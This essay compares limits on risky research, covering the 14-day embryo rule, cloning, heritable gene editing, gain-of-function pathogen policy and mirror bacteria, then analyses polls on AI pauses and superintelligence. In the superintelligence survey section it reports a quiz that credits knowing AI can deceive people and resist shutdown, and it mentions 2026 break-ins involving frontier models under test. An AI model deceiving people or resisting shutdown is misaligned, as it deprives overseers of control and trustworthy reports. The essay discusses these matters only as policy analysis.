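For decades, embryos rarely survived in the laboratory for much more than a week. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that in 2016 one American and one British team kept them alive for about two weeks, then ended the experiments to respect the limit. Only the British team was legally required to stop. Scientists now destroy embryos because of the law rather than because they can't keep them alive, according to a briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that advises on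 ethical questions in biology and medicine.

The limit's durability has therefore been tested for only about ten of its 36 years. No breach has become publicly known in that time, which is mildly encouraging, but pressure to change the limit began almost as soon as it started to restrict research.

In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists follow in many countries, took the growing of embryos beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited activities. It did not set a new limit, but called for public discussion in each country and said that research committees could consider such experiments where the public broadly supported them and the law allowed them. The guidelines have no legal force, so Britain's 14-day limit stayed in place, but it no longer had the profession's backing.

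In late 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit on embryo research from 14 to 28 days, as reported in BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The heart and nervous system begin to form in those extra two weeks, and researchers hope that studying this period would help them understand miscarriage and congenital disease. After 28 days they can learn more from tissue donated after abortions. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledged that some opponents reject all embryo research, while others accept the present law but want scientists to make more use of the first 14 days before asking for more time.

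A deeper objection is that people who disliked embryo research accepted a compromise in 1990, and they may conclude that the concession was worthless if Parliament moves the limit as soon as it becomes inconvenient. They would then have some reason to distrust a 28-day limit too. The best reply is that the committee weighed the embryo's status against the benefits of research, and the possible benefits are now larger. That is a legitimate reason to revise a limit, but it applies to almost any limit on a technology that keeps improving.

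*Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*, in BBC Science Focus, describes a British exercise in which participants spent 15 hours on the subject and met scientists, ethicists and people with experience of IVF. Most came to support some extension or change if regulation was strict. The campaign group Right To Life UK complains that the HFEA ignored overwhelming opposition in its own consultation. Neither result shows what an ordinary voter thinks, because people who answer consultations are usually those who care most, and people who spend hours with experts are no longer typical of the public.

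The law had not changed by December 2026. In June the House of Lords debated whether fertility law was still adequate, on a motion from a former head of the HFEA (Hansard, 2026). In July ministers said they were considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation, according to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment*. The Nuffield Council had planned to publish a review of the limit in the autumn, and in early December the website for its *Public dialogue* still presented the question as open.

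The Netherlands has widened the embryo research it permits without changing its time limit. On 10 November 2026 its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, when previously they could use only those left over from IVF. Scientists must still stop at 14 days and may not implant the embryos, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The Dutch government's health advisers had recommended a 28-day limit in 2023.

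### Cloning and the trouble with definitions

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They took the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell, which holds most of its DNA, and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Reproductive cloning would use this method to produce a baby. Scientists can also clone embryos for research without implanting them.

Britain's simple limit depended on the 1990 Act's definition of an embryo, which referred to fertilisation. Cloning doesn't involve fertilisation, so in November 2001 a judge agreed with an anti-abortion group that the Act didn't cover cloned embryos. This left nobody with the power to stop a doctor from implanting one. Within three weeks, Parliament banned implanting them. Higher courts later decided that the Act had always covered cloned embryos.

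Scientists have since recreated the same problem by growing stem cells into structures that closely resemble early embryos. These models have no day of fertilisation from which to count, and a limit based on a number is easy to check only while everybody agrees on what to count. In Britain the models fall outside the law on embryos, while in Australia a legal interpretation that treats them as embryos has effectively halted research, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The council recommends a separate category in British law, with a ban on implanting the models and supervised trials of lighter rules.

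Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, and no one has shown that a cloned person exists. But cloning was easy to give up, because it took 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, the risks to a child were obvious, and hardly anybody needed a clone. Since 2001, roughly 80 to 90% of Americans have told Gallup that cloning humans is morally wrong.

Even so, governments failed to agree on a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning cloned embryos for research too, and Britain and other countries that wanted the research refused. The United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The same disagreement blocked a federal ban in the United States, where the House of Representatives twice passed a bill against both uses but the Senate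 never passed a ban. People who opposed all cloning would not accept a ban on reproductive cloning alone, because it seemed to approve cloning for research.

### Heritable gene editing

Gene editing in a patient changes cells in the blood or liver, for example, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. In heritable editing, a doctor edits an embryo and implants it, and the resulting child can pass the changes on.

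In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to keep the babies from catching the virus from their father. The edits did not match the natural variant known to protect people from HIV, and they might have caused harmful mutations elsewhere in the genome.

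Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting edited embryos but set no criminal penalty. In 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime. He has since left prison and continues to work on gene editing without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). The prohibition failed once because a small team with ordinary laboratory equipment could ignore it in secret. But scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo.

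The scandal does not seem to have harmed gene editing as a treatment for patients. British and American regulators approved the first treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Companies that make such treatments have a strong interest in keeping them separate from heritable editing, and have become some of the most active supporters of the limit on it.

In May 2025 three organisations from the gene therapy field called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They argued that it was unsafe, that patients had little need for it and that society had not agreed on the ethics. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also warned that moving too soon could damage the credibility of genetic medicine as a whole. The Alliance has more than 400 members, including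 companies that sell or develop treatments for patients. These companies will lose money if fear of heritable editing spreads to other genetic medicine, so they have a commercial motive to defend the limit.

The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes, and it is unclear when it would end. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) mentions both "at least the next 10 years" and waiting for adequate ethical and legal frameworks, but doesn't specify who would decide that the frameworks are adequate. Better containment, which was enough to end the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, was a much more practical condition.

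### Companies at the edge of the ban

Several American companies want to make heritable editing acceptable. Cathy Tie's Origin Genomics tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos in New York. One donor couple, who have also invested in the company, want to spare their children an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what she called a conflict between its founders. Preventive, in San Francisco, has reportedly raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its founder says it is doing only preclinical research and will publish the results before considering trials.

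This work is legal in the United States when privately funded. But testing an edited embryo in a pregnancy requires permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since 2015 Congress has used the agency's annual budget to bar it from considering applications to do so. Tie hopes to gather enough safety evidence to persuade Congress to drop the ban.

The American ban is also wider than it needs to be to prevent gene editing. It blocks a treatment that replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy and carry a little DNA. The treatment doesn't edit genes, but girls born from it can pass the new mitochondria to their own children. Britain made an exception for the treatment in 2015, and doctors there announced in 2025 that eight healthy babies had been born after it. Origin Genomics intends to offer the treatment if American law changes.

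Critics doubt that the companies will limit themselves to preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies that this is true of Origin. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo worries that clinics will open in countries with looser rules. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist in London, thinks the companies may be rushing and fears that a mistake would set back the whole field.

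Polls suggest that the public may not draw the line where the scientists do. In a survey published in the journal *Science* in 2017, about two-thirds of Americans accepted gene editing as a treatment, almost regardless of whether descendants would inherit the change. Heredity mattered more for enhancement, where 39% accepted changes confined to one person and 26% accepted heritable ones. The wording of the question also matters a great deal, since a poll by the news site STAT and Harvard a year earlier had found that 65% wanted to outlaw changes to unborn babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease.

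He's experiment doesn't appear to have turned Americans against every use of embryo editing. In an AP-NORC poll a few weeks after his announcement, 71% favoured editing embryos to prevent a fatal inherited disease, while 12% favoured it to make children more intelligent. If embryo editing becomes safe, a ban on using it against disease could lose public support long before a ban on enhancement does.

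## Experiments on dangerous pathogens and the proposed ban on mirror bacteria

Nobody has found a limit on pathogen research as easy to state as the 14-day limit on embryo research. Virologists sometimes alter a virus to learn what would make it more dangerous. The results may help them recognise a coming pandemic, but an accident could start one. American scientists and officials have restricted these experiments almost continuously since 2012 and have redefined the restricted work at least five times.

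### Bird flu and the first two pauses

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details that could help somebody misuse the work. In March 2012 it dropped that request for revised versions of the papers, by a unanimous vote on one and a vote of 12 to 6 on the other.

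By then 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had paused their own experiments. In January 2012 they promised not to do any work for 60 days that would make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals, and they ended up waiting a year. The limit was so narrow that it stopped little work anybody considered harmless, but it also left scientists free to make any other virus more transmissible. The researchers also decided for themselves when to resume, because they judged that some countries had met the conditions and others were close.

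The American health department began reviewing such projects before funding them in February 2013, again only for H5N1. Within weeks China reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, and in August the department extended the review to that strain.

One of its criteria was more far-sighted and let officials fund an experiment only if the resulting virus could also arise in nature. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise outside a laboratory, studying it does little to prepare for a pandemic, and a laboratory is the only likely source of a pandemic caused by it.

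The next pause followed safety lapses at American government laboratories in 2014. The laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved a virus that researchers had made more dangerous, but that October the government stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the respiratory route.

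The pause froze 21 projects, including attempts to develop animal tests for MERS vaccines and drugs, though officials later exempted ten of the 21. Scientists could still enhance viruses that the pause didn't cover, and they could use private money to enhance those it did. The pause was to last until the government had finished a "robust and broad" deliberation and adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. It could end without anyone showing that the experiments had become safer, whereas the biologists of 1974 were waiting for somebody to evaluate or contain the hazards.

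### Four projects in seven years

When the health department lifted its pause in December 2017, it defined the restricted work by its expected result instead of by the virus used. A project needed special review if scientists could reasonably expect it to enhance a pathogen into one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. This closed the gap that H7N9 had exposed, but the policy exempted surveillance and vaccine development even where they might create such a pathogen.

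Over the next seven years the department reviewed four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and turned down the fourth. Epstein, who worked on the 2017 rules at the White House, reports that the low number surprised the people who had drafted them. He cites a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misread the definition, but if not, most of this research was escaping review. GAO, Congress's auditing office, also found in 2023 that the policy was unclear and had gaps that might let risky work go ahead without proper oversight.

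A rule that lists restricted viruses is easy to check but soon out of date. A rule that defines restricted experiments by their results stays current longer, but someone has to predict the result before the experiment, and everyone else has to trust that prediction.

### COVID-19 and the meaning of "gain of function"

That trust broke down over research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. NIH had funded the Wuhan Institute of Virology to study hybrid bat coronaviruses, through an American group called EcoHealth Alliance. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 review covered the project, but it required the scientists to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one hybrid made mice sicker.

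NIH maintains that these viruses were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it. Many virologists think COVID-19 came from animals at a market, while others suspect a laboratory. Epstein finds no definitive evidence either way.

At a Senate hearing in July 2021, the Republican senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci shouted at each other about whether the Wuhan work funded by Fauci's institute at NIH was "gain-of-function" research. They were using different definitions. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that required the 2017 review. In genetics the phrase is broader than either definition and also covers modifying bacteria to make insulin.

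The phrase "gain-of-function" soon came to sound sinister. In January 2023 a group of virologists complained in *Virology under the Microscope* that people now equated gain-of-function research with engineering pandemic viruses, which the vast majority of virology experiments could not produce. The subject had also become partisan, and COSSA's *NIH Suspends Gain of Function Research* describes it as a point of contention for many Republicans in Congress since the pandemic.

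Trust in scientists also fell, but it is hard to say how much the dispute over Wuhan contributed. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists dropped from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in autumn 2023, when it was 86% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. School closures, mask rules and vaccine mandates may also have lowered trust in those years, and Pew asked about scientists in general. The dispute had a clearer effect on who could interpret the rules. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make its decision on Wuhan because the policy required subjective judgement, but critics thought the agency had excused its own grants.

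### From special review to prohibition

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease, and it dropped the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines, but it was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of lax rules, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but he regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

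Epstein was disappointed that the policy had abandoned the No Blue Sky principle. A scientist could now argue that experiments on an imaginary virus might yield knowledge worth the risk. The policy also covered only modified pathogens and extinct ones, so someone who made a harmless microbe dangerous or built a new germ from scratch might escape review. Like every earlier American policy, it applied only to government-funded research. When the federal advisory board discussed a wider rule in 2022, one member said that enforcing it was "beyond our charge" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, *COVID research transparency*, 2022).

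On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The following month NIH ended its support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest. But the deadline for a new policy passed in September. Critics who had hoped for a firm ban were dismayed, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology.

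The suspension stopped some work that few people had considered dangerous. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Twelve of these fell into the order's category for work that makes a germ resist treatment or evade detection. In a July 2025 letter, the American Society for Microbiology protested that NIH had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years.

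ASM represents the scientists who lost funding, but NIH's own account explains how this could happen. Staff at Fauci's old institute had listed every project that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called this judgement inappropriate and said that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered staff to submit the full list. Memoli also flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. The staff NIH overruled were the people best placed to keep the limit narrow, but they worked for the institute that had funded the research in Wuhan.

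The replacement policy appeared in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) denies federal money to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct one. Research that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome may go ahead if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban. In the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented this as the first explicit prohibition.

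ASM (2026) called the difference between "substantial risk" and "could potentially" ambiguous. A scientist who misjudges it may lose access to federal funding for up to five years, so cautious scientists will probably avoid research near the boundary. A surge of patients that disrupts hospitals would count as harm to society even without a pandemic, and losses in farm trade might too.

Lipsitch was less enthusiastic this time. He told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, another critic of these experiments, was pleased, and in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* he praised the separate review of borderline cases because no list can cover everything that biologists will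 try.

Private laboratories without federal funding do not have to follow the policy, though the government "strongly" encourages them to. Scientists may design dangerous germs on a computer, unless a country or institution of concern is involved, but the restrictions apply once they propose to make the germs. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

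Experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The riskiest experiments may not be essential, however. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement on how much these experiments had directly led to vaccines or treatments, although they had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread. But the ban extends well beyond research on potential pandemics, so it may stop useful work that GAO did not assess.

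The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### The cuts to mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells a short-lived genetic instruction to make a piece of a virus, which teaches the immune system to recognise the virus. In May 2025 the health department cancelled an award to Moderna worth more than $700 million, mainly for bird flu vaccines. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. If fear of engineered viruses caused these cuts, that fear had spread from dangerous experiments to mRNA vaccines, which are one of the best defences against an outbreak such experiments could cause.

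Some evidence supports this. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who made the cuts, had written a book accusing officials of covering up a laboratory origin for COVID-19. Minnesota legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that treated mRNA vaccines as biological weapons. Bhattacharya defended the August cuts partly by arguing that the technology had lost the public's trust. That would be consistent with distrust spreading from laboratory research to vaccines, but he did not blame laboratory research for the distrust.

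The evidence for separate causes is stronger. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines since at least 2005. In August 2025 he argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. Many scientists objected that the vaccines had prevented a huge number of severe illnesses and deaths, but neither side was arguing about laboratory leaks. Mandates and a rare side effect, heart inflammation in young men, had made the COVID-19 vaccines unpopular with many Republicans. The department also said its other uses of mRNA were unaffected.

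As a replacement, the department announced a programme, reportedly worth $500 million, to develop vaccines from whole killed viruses, using a method that Memoli had helped to create. Manufacturers have to grow live virus to make these vaccines but not to make mRNA vaccines, so somebody worried mainly about laboratory accidents would have chosen mRNA. The pandemic probably made many people distrust both virologists and vaccine makers, without one distrust causing the other.

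### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed a ban on creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one of them. DNA is right-handed, for example, and proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Immune systems, most medicines and the viruses that attack bacteria work by fitting the shapes of natural molecules, so they might not work against it. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, the scientists' paper in Science, warned that such a bacterium could spread out of control and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

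According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists who warned against mirror organisms had considered creating them a long-term goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. They estimated that the ability to create them was at least a decade away.

They object to whole organisms because organisms multiply. Mirror molecules can't multiply, so an unsafe mirror drug harms only the patients who take it. Such drugs are promising because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system barely reacts to them, and mirror bacteria are frightening for much the same reason. The group wants funders not to support creating mirror organisms, but it wants research on mirror molecules to continue under oversight.

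The scientists would reconsider if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life posed no exceptional danger. They would not accept engineered containment as a substitute, according to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*. Their position is far stricter than the graded containment rules for recombinant DNA. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the American research institute RAND reasons that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND therefore wants the United States to work with China on prevention now.

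Some people doubt that the danger is so great. A mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients found in nature. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) reports that British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Nobody has observed how a complete mirror organism would behave, and the obvious way to test this would require making one.

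The line between molecules and organisms is also less clear than it sounds. Cells build proteins with structures called ribosomes. A mirror ribosome would help chemists make mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell, as RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* explains. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou has worked for years towards a mirror ribosome, has argued against stopping such research while mirror cells are still far off.

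Wain-Hobson thinks the line permits too much. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall support gain-of-function research but reject mirror organisms, because they consider even a remote chance of an existential accident too much. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson replies that their test should also rule out enhanced flu viruses. Imperiale and Casadevall could answer that flu already threatens people, so research on it may help, whereas mirror bacteria will threaten nobody unless somebody makes them. This answer applies the No Blue Sky principle, which separates the two cases but doesn't show that every flu experiment is worth the risk.

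Governments have begun to act on the warning. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which closes one of the gaps Epstein had found in the 2024 version, but it doesn't mention mirror ribosomes. Scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general issued their own warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss how to regulate the field.

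The proposed ban on mirror bacteria has so far avoided the partisan fight over gain-of-function research, perhaps because almost nobody would have to give anything up. No company sells mirror bacteria, and chemists who make mirror drugs have good reason to want a clear line between their work and the organisms. The 14-day limit on embryo research was also easy to obey until scientists learned how to grow embryos for that long.

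## What people object to in AI: polls and experiments

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, whereas nobody depends on mirror bacteria. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, put the share at 49% in February, up from about a third in 2024. A narrow limit on dangerous training would let these users keep their current chatbots. Such a limit would be easier to keep narrow if people already distinguished ordinary AI from the development of dangerous AI. Polls give only partial evidence of whether they do, because most poll questions refer to "AI" without specifying which kind.

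### Bad for society, good for me

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. But 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Ipsos polled members of its KnowledgePanel, whom it recruits at random.

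The poll totals don't show that Americans dislike AI in general but like the AI they use. If everyone who called AI bad for them also called it bad for society, only about 8% of Americans would have answered the two questions differently. The real share is probably higher, but the gap isn't unique to AI, since Americans usually report being happier with their own lives than with the state of the country.

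Gottfried and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked about the next 20 years. They found that 40% expected AI's effect on society to be negative and 16% positive, compared with 31% and 23% for its effect on themselves. A Quinnipiac University poll in March found more hostility to everyday AI. More than half (55%) thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (The Star, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds*, 2026). The share who thought so about education rose from 54% to 64% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). So people object to some of the AI that a narrow limit would leave alone. For example, a ban on larger training runs wouldn't help a parent who doesn't want chatbots writing homework.

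People distinguish between uses of AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans reject a role for AI in religion or matchmaking, are more open to it for forecasting the weather and developing medicines, and would let it help with daily tasks. Europeans similarly accepted genetically modified medicines but not food. But a single frontier model can write a sermon and help to design a drug, so a rule about training can't separate the uses people accept from those they reject. Attitudes to different uses are also related. In a survey of 2,500 adults in March, CBS News (2026) found that people who wouldn't let AI manage their money or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose its use for military analysis.

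Disapproval has not stopped people from using AI. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. In the same Pew survey, 30% of Americans said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Some people may use AI because their employer expects it, but spillover can evidently worsen people's opinion of AI without making them use it less, at least while the product is free and convenient.

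### Which dangers people have in mind

In the October poll for ABC, most people also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%), leave people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increase economic inequality (54%). One-third (33%) saw a high risk of human extinction, and 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

Poll results on extinction risk depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters agreed that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. People can think a catastrophe is possible without thinking the risk is high. The 62% and the 33% are both accurate because they answer different questions, but campaigners will prefer the higher figure and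 their opponents the lower one.

More people worry about AI's effect on jobs than about extinction, however pollsters word the question. In the Reuters poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration. A September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

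This is awkward for supporters of a limit meant to prevent superintelligence, who could attract many more people by talking about jobs. A ban on larger training runs might save some jobs from future models, but companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already have. People who supported the ban to protect their jobs would then have good reason to demand limits on inference too. Concern about hacking fits a narrow limit better, because the break-ins of 2026 involved frontier models in training or testing. But people who worried about hacking may have been thinking of criminals using ordinary chatbots.

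Some apparent opposition to AI may be about something else. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) cites a Fox News poll in which opponents of data centres mentioned concerns about energy and water far more often than dislike of AI.

### Slower, paused or stopped

Polls on the pace of AI have produced similar results. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% at the start of June. All three questions were about AI as a whole, so someone annoyed by new chatbot buttons in every program could give the same answer as someone who fears superintelligence.

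Other pollsters have asked people whether they prefer caution or speed, or how companies should proceed. The results below come from Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), Fox News, and UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, which reports a poll conducted for CNBC.

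| Date | Sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% slow, 8% speed up |
| June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A careful, controlled approach, or moving as fast as possible to be first | 75% careful among Democrats, and the same among Republicans |
| May 2025 | 2,123 adults | Companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time | 77% agreed |
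| December 2025 | 1,001 voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| October 2026 | 1,000 voters | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue |

The large majorities for caution mean less than they seem to, because hardly anyone opposes being careful. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, commissioned the 2023 and 2024 polls. Its 2024 question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal that is hard to oppose.

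The CNBC question is a much better test because it specified a halt and included a reason to reject it. Hart Research Associates, a Democratic polling firm, and Public Opinion Strategies, a Republican one, interviewed registered voters from 14 to 18 October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Voters still favored a pause by 20 points. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, however, nearly 55% wanted companies to continue while Congress prepared rules, and 27% wanted a pause.

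The pause in CNBC's poll would end once Congress acted, whether or not anyone had shown the systems to be safe, so a weak law could end it. Even a strong law might not reassure people, just as labelling didn't win Europeans over to GM food. CNBC's pollsters also asked about "advanced" systems, which voters may have understood in many ways, and about a pause in developing AI, which is broader than a ban on training runs above some size.

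Very few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, after Hugging Face but before OpenAI's second pause. Most wanted to slow AI down, though most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They also hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. Americans took a similar view of reactors after Three Mile Island. A public with these views could support either a narrow limit or a broad slowdown, though the pollsters' questions were closer to the broad slowdown.

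### When pollsters ask about superintelligence

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, is the clearest attempt to separate kinds of AI. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, was hardly neutral, having called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI and chose how each should be developed. "Expert-level AI" could work on its own and match skilled people across many kinds of task. "Superhuman AI" would greatly exceed the best people at virtually every mental task and could design better AI. Respondents counted as "not bought in" if they thought nobody should develop the technology, either ever or before confirming that it was safe and controllable. This group made up 56% of respondents for Expert-level AI and 64% for Superhuman AI. Only 17% wanted development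 of Expert-level AI to proceed through normal business or as fast as possible, and only 16% wanted this for Superhuman AI.

People objected more to superintelligence, but only by eight points. This may be because the milder description was already alarming: it covered systems that could run a company or write software for power grids without human guidance. The survey had no matching question about a translation app, so it can't show how sharply respondents would distinguish either kind of AI from everyday tools.

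Thirty percent of respondents would never allow superhuman AI, and about 34% would allow it once somebody had shown it to be safe. These two groups, 64% in total, would agree on a limit now but disagree about when to lift it. People who accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research were similarly divided.

Some 67% of respondents also thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superintelligence. Since 64% did not support developing it, at least 31% must have held both views. Their opposition would be the first to weaken if they came to think the limit was delaying treatments.

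Just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many also supported regulating AI like ordinary software. Respondents could support several approaches, including some that conflict, so these answers show which policies people find acceptable when an interviewer describes them, but not which they would choose.

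In the survey, people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those with a high score on a quiz about what AI could already do, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superintelligence, compared with 48% of those with a low score. The quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so it partly measured whether respondents already thought AI was dangerous, and the gap doesn't show that knowledge causes concern. Daily users and technology workers were more open to unrestricted development.

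British opinion looks similar, with more support for requiring proof of safety than for a ban. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for Control AI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Of those polled, 60% would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% would make developers prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.

### Changes since 2023

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023 and have mostly stayed worried. Pew has repeatedly asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share has kept rising only among adults under 30.

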